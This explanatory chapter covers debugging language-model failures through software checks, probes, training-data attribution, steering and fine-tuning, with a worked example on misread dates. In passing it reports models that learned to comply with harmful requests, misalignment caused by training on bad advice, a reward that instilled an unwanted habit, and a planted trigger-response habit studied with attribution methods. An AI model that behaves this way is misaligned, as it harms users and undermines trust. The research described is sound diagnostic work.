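No method can yet guarantee a repair for a model that writes free text, so developers must choose among imperfect repairs and test them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because a failure that seems to come from the model's weights may have a simpler cause. Knowing where the failure appears inside the model helps in a different way at each step.

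| Step | What a location can contribute |
|---|---|
| Check the input and the surrounding software | Very little, since reading the exact prompt is quicker |
| Identify the kind of fault | Evidence that rules out some causes |
| Look for a source in the training data | A direction for finding suspect examples |
| Try repairs, starting with the easiest to undo | A place to steer or fine-tune |
| Test for damage | The correct behaviours that use the same component |

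Suppose a company uses a language model to copy delivery dates from suppliers' notes into a database. Most suppliers are American and write the month first, but some are British and write the day first. In a sample of 2,000 notes, the model gets 200 dates wrong, nearly all of them from British suppliers. For example, it records 03/04 as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3.

### Check the input and the software first

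Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study repeated questions rather than needless ones. Their agents would ask a legitimate question, receive the answer, and then ask again instead of acting. This happened in 45 to 67 percent of episodes across three models, often enough to look like a serious fault in the models themselves.

Before looking for where in the model the failure occurred, the researchers checked the software that assembled the agents' prompts. The prompt for the second turn left out the agent's earlier question, so the agent had no record of asking it. When the researchers put the question back, the repetition fell to zero in both models they retested, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

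If they had started with the weights, they might have found a direction for repeated questions and suppressed it. That would have hidden a software bug that a one-line change could fix. It could also have stopped the agents from asking again when an answer was unclear.

The same symptom can also come from the weights. Qwen began repeating questions after the researchers fine-tuned all its layers, even though its prompts now included the earlier question. OLMo-2-1B, a model they had screened out of the study, repeated its question in all 100 test cases. Correcting the prompt and running the model again can show which cause is at work.

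Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in a commercial product. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the tool delete it on every later turn as well. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and engineers took more than a week to find it. Fixing the software solved the problem without any change to the model.

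Software can also distort the measurement of a failure, as the list of warning phrases did in the study of patient messages. When Zavattari and colleagues tested OLMo-3, their program ran past the end of a reply and added the next speaker's label, so the correct action "d1" became "d1user" and counted as an error. The unrepaired model therefore looked worse than it was, which made every repair look better. Another bug left one of the model's attention weights empty, so different prompts produced identical activations, and any location found in them would have been meaningless.

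The date errors also have a software cause. In 120 of the 200 cases, the company's program had cut off the top of the note, including the supplier's address, so the model couldn't tell that the supplier was British. Restoring the address corrects 110 of the errors and causes no new ones. That leaves 90 errors, a rate of 4.5 percent.

### Identify the kind of fault

The remaining errors could have several causes, which call for different repairs. The evidence in this table only suggests a cause, and one failure can have more than one.

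| Kind of fault | Typical evidence | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The failure disappears when the prompt is complete | Correct the software |
| Missing knowledge | The model fails however the user asks | Put the fact in the prompt, or train the model on it |
| Unused knowledge | A probe finds the right information, but the model acts against it | Gated steering, or training on when to use the information |
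| Bad habit | The same behaviour appears whatever the input | An instruction, or a change to the training data or reward |

A probe can help distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. In tests by Zavattari and colleagues, for example, a probe showed that four of the five models had recognised requests as clear but still asked needless questions about them. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

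In 84 of the 90 remaining date errors, a probe correctly identifies the supplier's country. The model also answers correctly when the team asks how British suppliers write dates. Most of the errors are therefore unlikely to come from missing knowledge, and a better guess is that the model doesn't use what it knows.

The team then finds a direction at layer 20 that pushes the model towards reading the month first, and confirms that weakening it corrects many of the errors. The direction is just as active on American notes, where the month does come first. Any repair that weakens it could make the model misread those dates, so the team adds more American notes to its tests.

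### Look for a source in the training data

A developer who trained the model can also look for the data or reward that caused the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. The company's models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1.

The main clue was that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers that mentioned them. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and reusing the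 model's own answers as training data may have reinforced it.

OpenAI found the cause by counting words and comparing rewards, without locating anything inside the model. It removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But changing the training data repairs only models not yet trained. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt.

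Activations can help find the source of a failure when it is less obvious. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

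The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before Claude began to answer, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions often contained false details, so the researchers used them to form the hypothesis and relied on the training data to support it. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

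Automatic methods for finding the training examples responsible for an unwanted behaviour have a mixed record. Many compare gradients, giving an example a high score if training on it would push the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by removing examples and retraining. Their model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice.

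| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest-scoring 20% | about 40% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | almost 55% |

The scores were informative, but removing the worst fifth of the data fell far short of repairing the model. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of them, so filtering could work only if it removed nearly all the bad advice. The scores were also most useful for the model that produced them.

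Rosser and Lee tried many kinds of attribution method in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, and for most behaviours none did better than removing random documents. One target was the sentence "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 percent of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", but filtering out 10 percent of all documents didn't make the model say it less often.

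Refusal was an exception, and Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had more success with it. During training, the model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. A probe identified examples responsible for the change, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. Filtering data with information from inside the model also worked in *Concept Influence*, where training on only the "safest" 5 percent of a dataset produced a model as capable as one trained on all of it, with less harmful output.

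These methods need controls as much as steering does. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Attribution methods seemed good at finding the responsible training attempts mostly because they identified steps where the model was learning anything at all. Within those steps, they were barely better than chance at finding the attempts that had taught the habit. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

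The company with the date errors can't inspect the original training data, but it fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of its own notes. With a simple count, it can see that only 12 of them had British dates. The obvious response is to add British examples, and the company doesn't need an attribution method to do that.

### Start with the repair that is easiest to undo

Zavattari and colleagues suggest starting with the repairs that take the fewest resources and are easiest to undo. They would try the software first, then the prompt, then gated steering, and finally the weights. A developer can add or delete a prompt instruction in minutes. Gated steering is also easy to switch off, but it requires access to the activations. Changing the weights takes training data and computing time, and can affect how the model responds to every input.

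Even an easily reversible change needs testing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code an instruction to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests after release showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

A probe can also be useful without steering. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag likely errors for a person to review. This avoids the problem of turning a readable signal into a better answer, but reviewers then have to deal with false alarms.

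Before comparing repairs, the company decides that a repair may leave at most 40 of 2,000 dates wrong and may make at most 10 correct dates wrong. The company then tests four candidates on 2,000 new notes, of which the unrepaired model gets 90 wrong. The prompt tells the model to check the supplier's country, and both LoRAs train on the same notes, which include many more British examples than before.

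| Repair | Errors mended | Correct dates broken | Wrong dates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 40 | 12 | 62 |
| Gated steering at layer 20 | 63 | 21 | 48 |
| LoRA on layers 17 to 23 | 72 | 30 | 48 |
| LoRA on all layers | 74 | 8 | 24 |

The instruction meets neither limit but reduces errors, so the company uses it as a stopgap. Gated steering fixes more errors but also breaks more correct dates. The LoRA confined to the located layers breaks 30 correct dates, 27 of them American, because it learned to put the day first too often.

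Training all the layers fixed slightly more errors and broke far fewer correct dates, so the company dropped both repairs that targeted the located failure. If it had compared the restricted LoRA only with the unrepaired model, it could have reported that the repair nearly halved the errors. Locating the failure was still useful, because it led the team to test more American dates, where most of the damage appeared.

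The company now runs the full LoRA once on a final 2,000 notes, with the stopgap instruction removed. The unrepaired model gets 88 of these dates wrong. The LoRA fixes 68 of them but introduces 7 new errors, leaving 27. A 2 percent error rate would mean about 40 errors, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 2 percent. The company also checks the model's other tasks before deploying the repair.

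The restricted LoRA might have worked better on another model, as it did on Qwen in the experiments on needless questions. No simple measurement reliably predicted which repair would work better in those experiments, so a developer who has the resources to train both should compare them.

### How useful interpretability has to be

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by what it allows people to do. They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They assess work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested that action. A finding that two layers interact, for example, gives a developer little to act on.

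They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with one another. The direction at layer 20 would meet their definition of actionable because it changed what the team tested, but the repairs based on it would fail this comparison. Finding where a model fails can therefore help researchers decide what to test even when it doesn't lead to a repair worth using.

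A more demanding view treats interpretability as a form of debugging, with localization, intervention and certification as its goals. Localization requires searching a defined set of inputs for counterexamples, where the failure occurs without the suspected mechanism or the mechanism is active without the failure. Intervention means changing the mechanism so that the failure disappears and nothing else in the set gets worse. Certification means proving that the change achieves both for every input in the set. This is a narrower goal than proving that the model will never misbehave. Engineers can similarly prove that one routine in a web browser handles memory safely without proving that the browser will never crash.

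Much of the evidence on language models does not meet this standard at the first stage. The late layers that push Qwen toward a wrong minus also push it toward correct ones, so a search would quickly find counterexamples. The three goals don't have to come in that order. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing one layer after another and proved that their repairs worked on the chosen inputs, without first finding the cause of the errors. A developer who mainly needs a guarantee may therefore get it without a full explanation, though so far only for networks much simpler than a chatbot.

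*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that understanding is worth having even without a practical use. It responds to Neel Nanda's call for "pragmatic interpretability", not to the debugging view. Bau draws a comparison with Venetian glassmakers, who by 1600 were making reading spectacles. Galileo later ground Venetian glass into telescope lenses. The telescope soon proved valuable for spotting distant ships, but Galileo also pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and one they can take apart.

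Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research has value and don't ask every study to produce a repair. They disagree with Bau mainly about how much practical results should count in judging the field. Causal tracing shows why this is hard to settle study by study. Bau lists the paper that introduced it as an example of fundamental science, but that paper also introduced ROME. Tracing later proved useful for choosing which token to edit, but a poor guide to which layer.

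The argument for curiosity is a reason to fund research, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular system is safe to use. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect malfunctions. Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people find and correct errors, instead of assuming that being able to read a model's internal state is enough.
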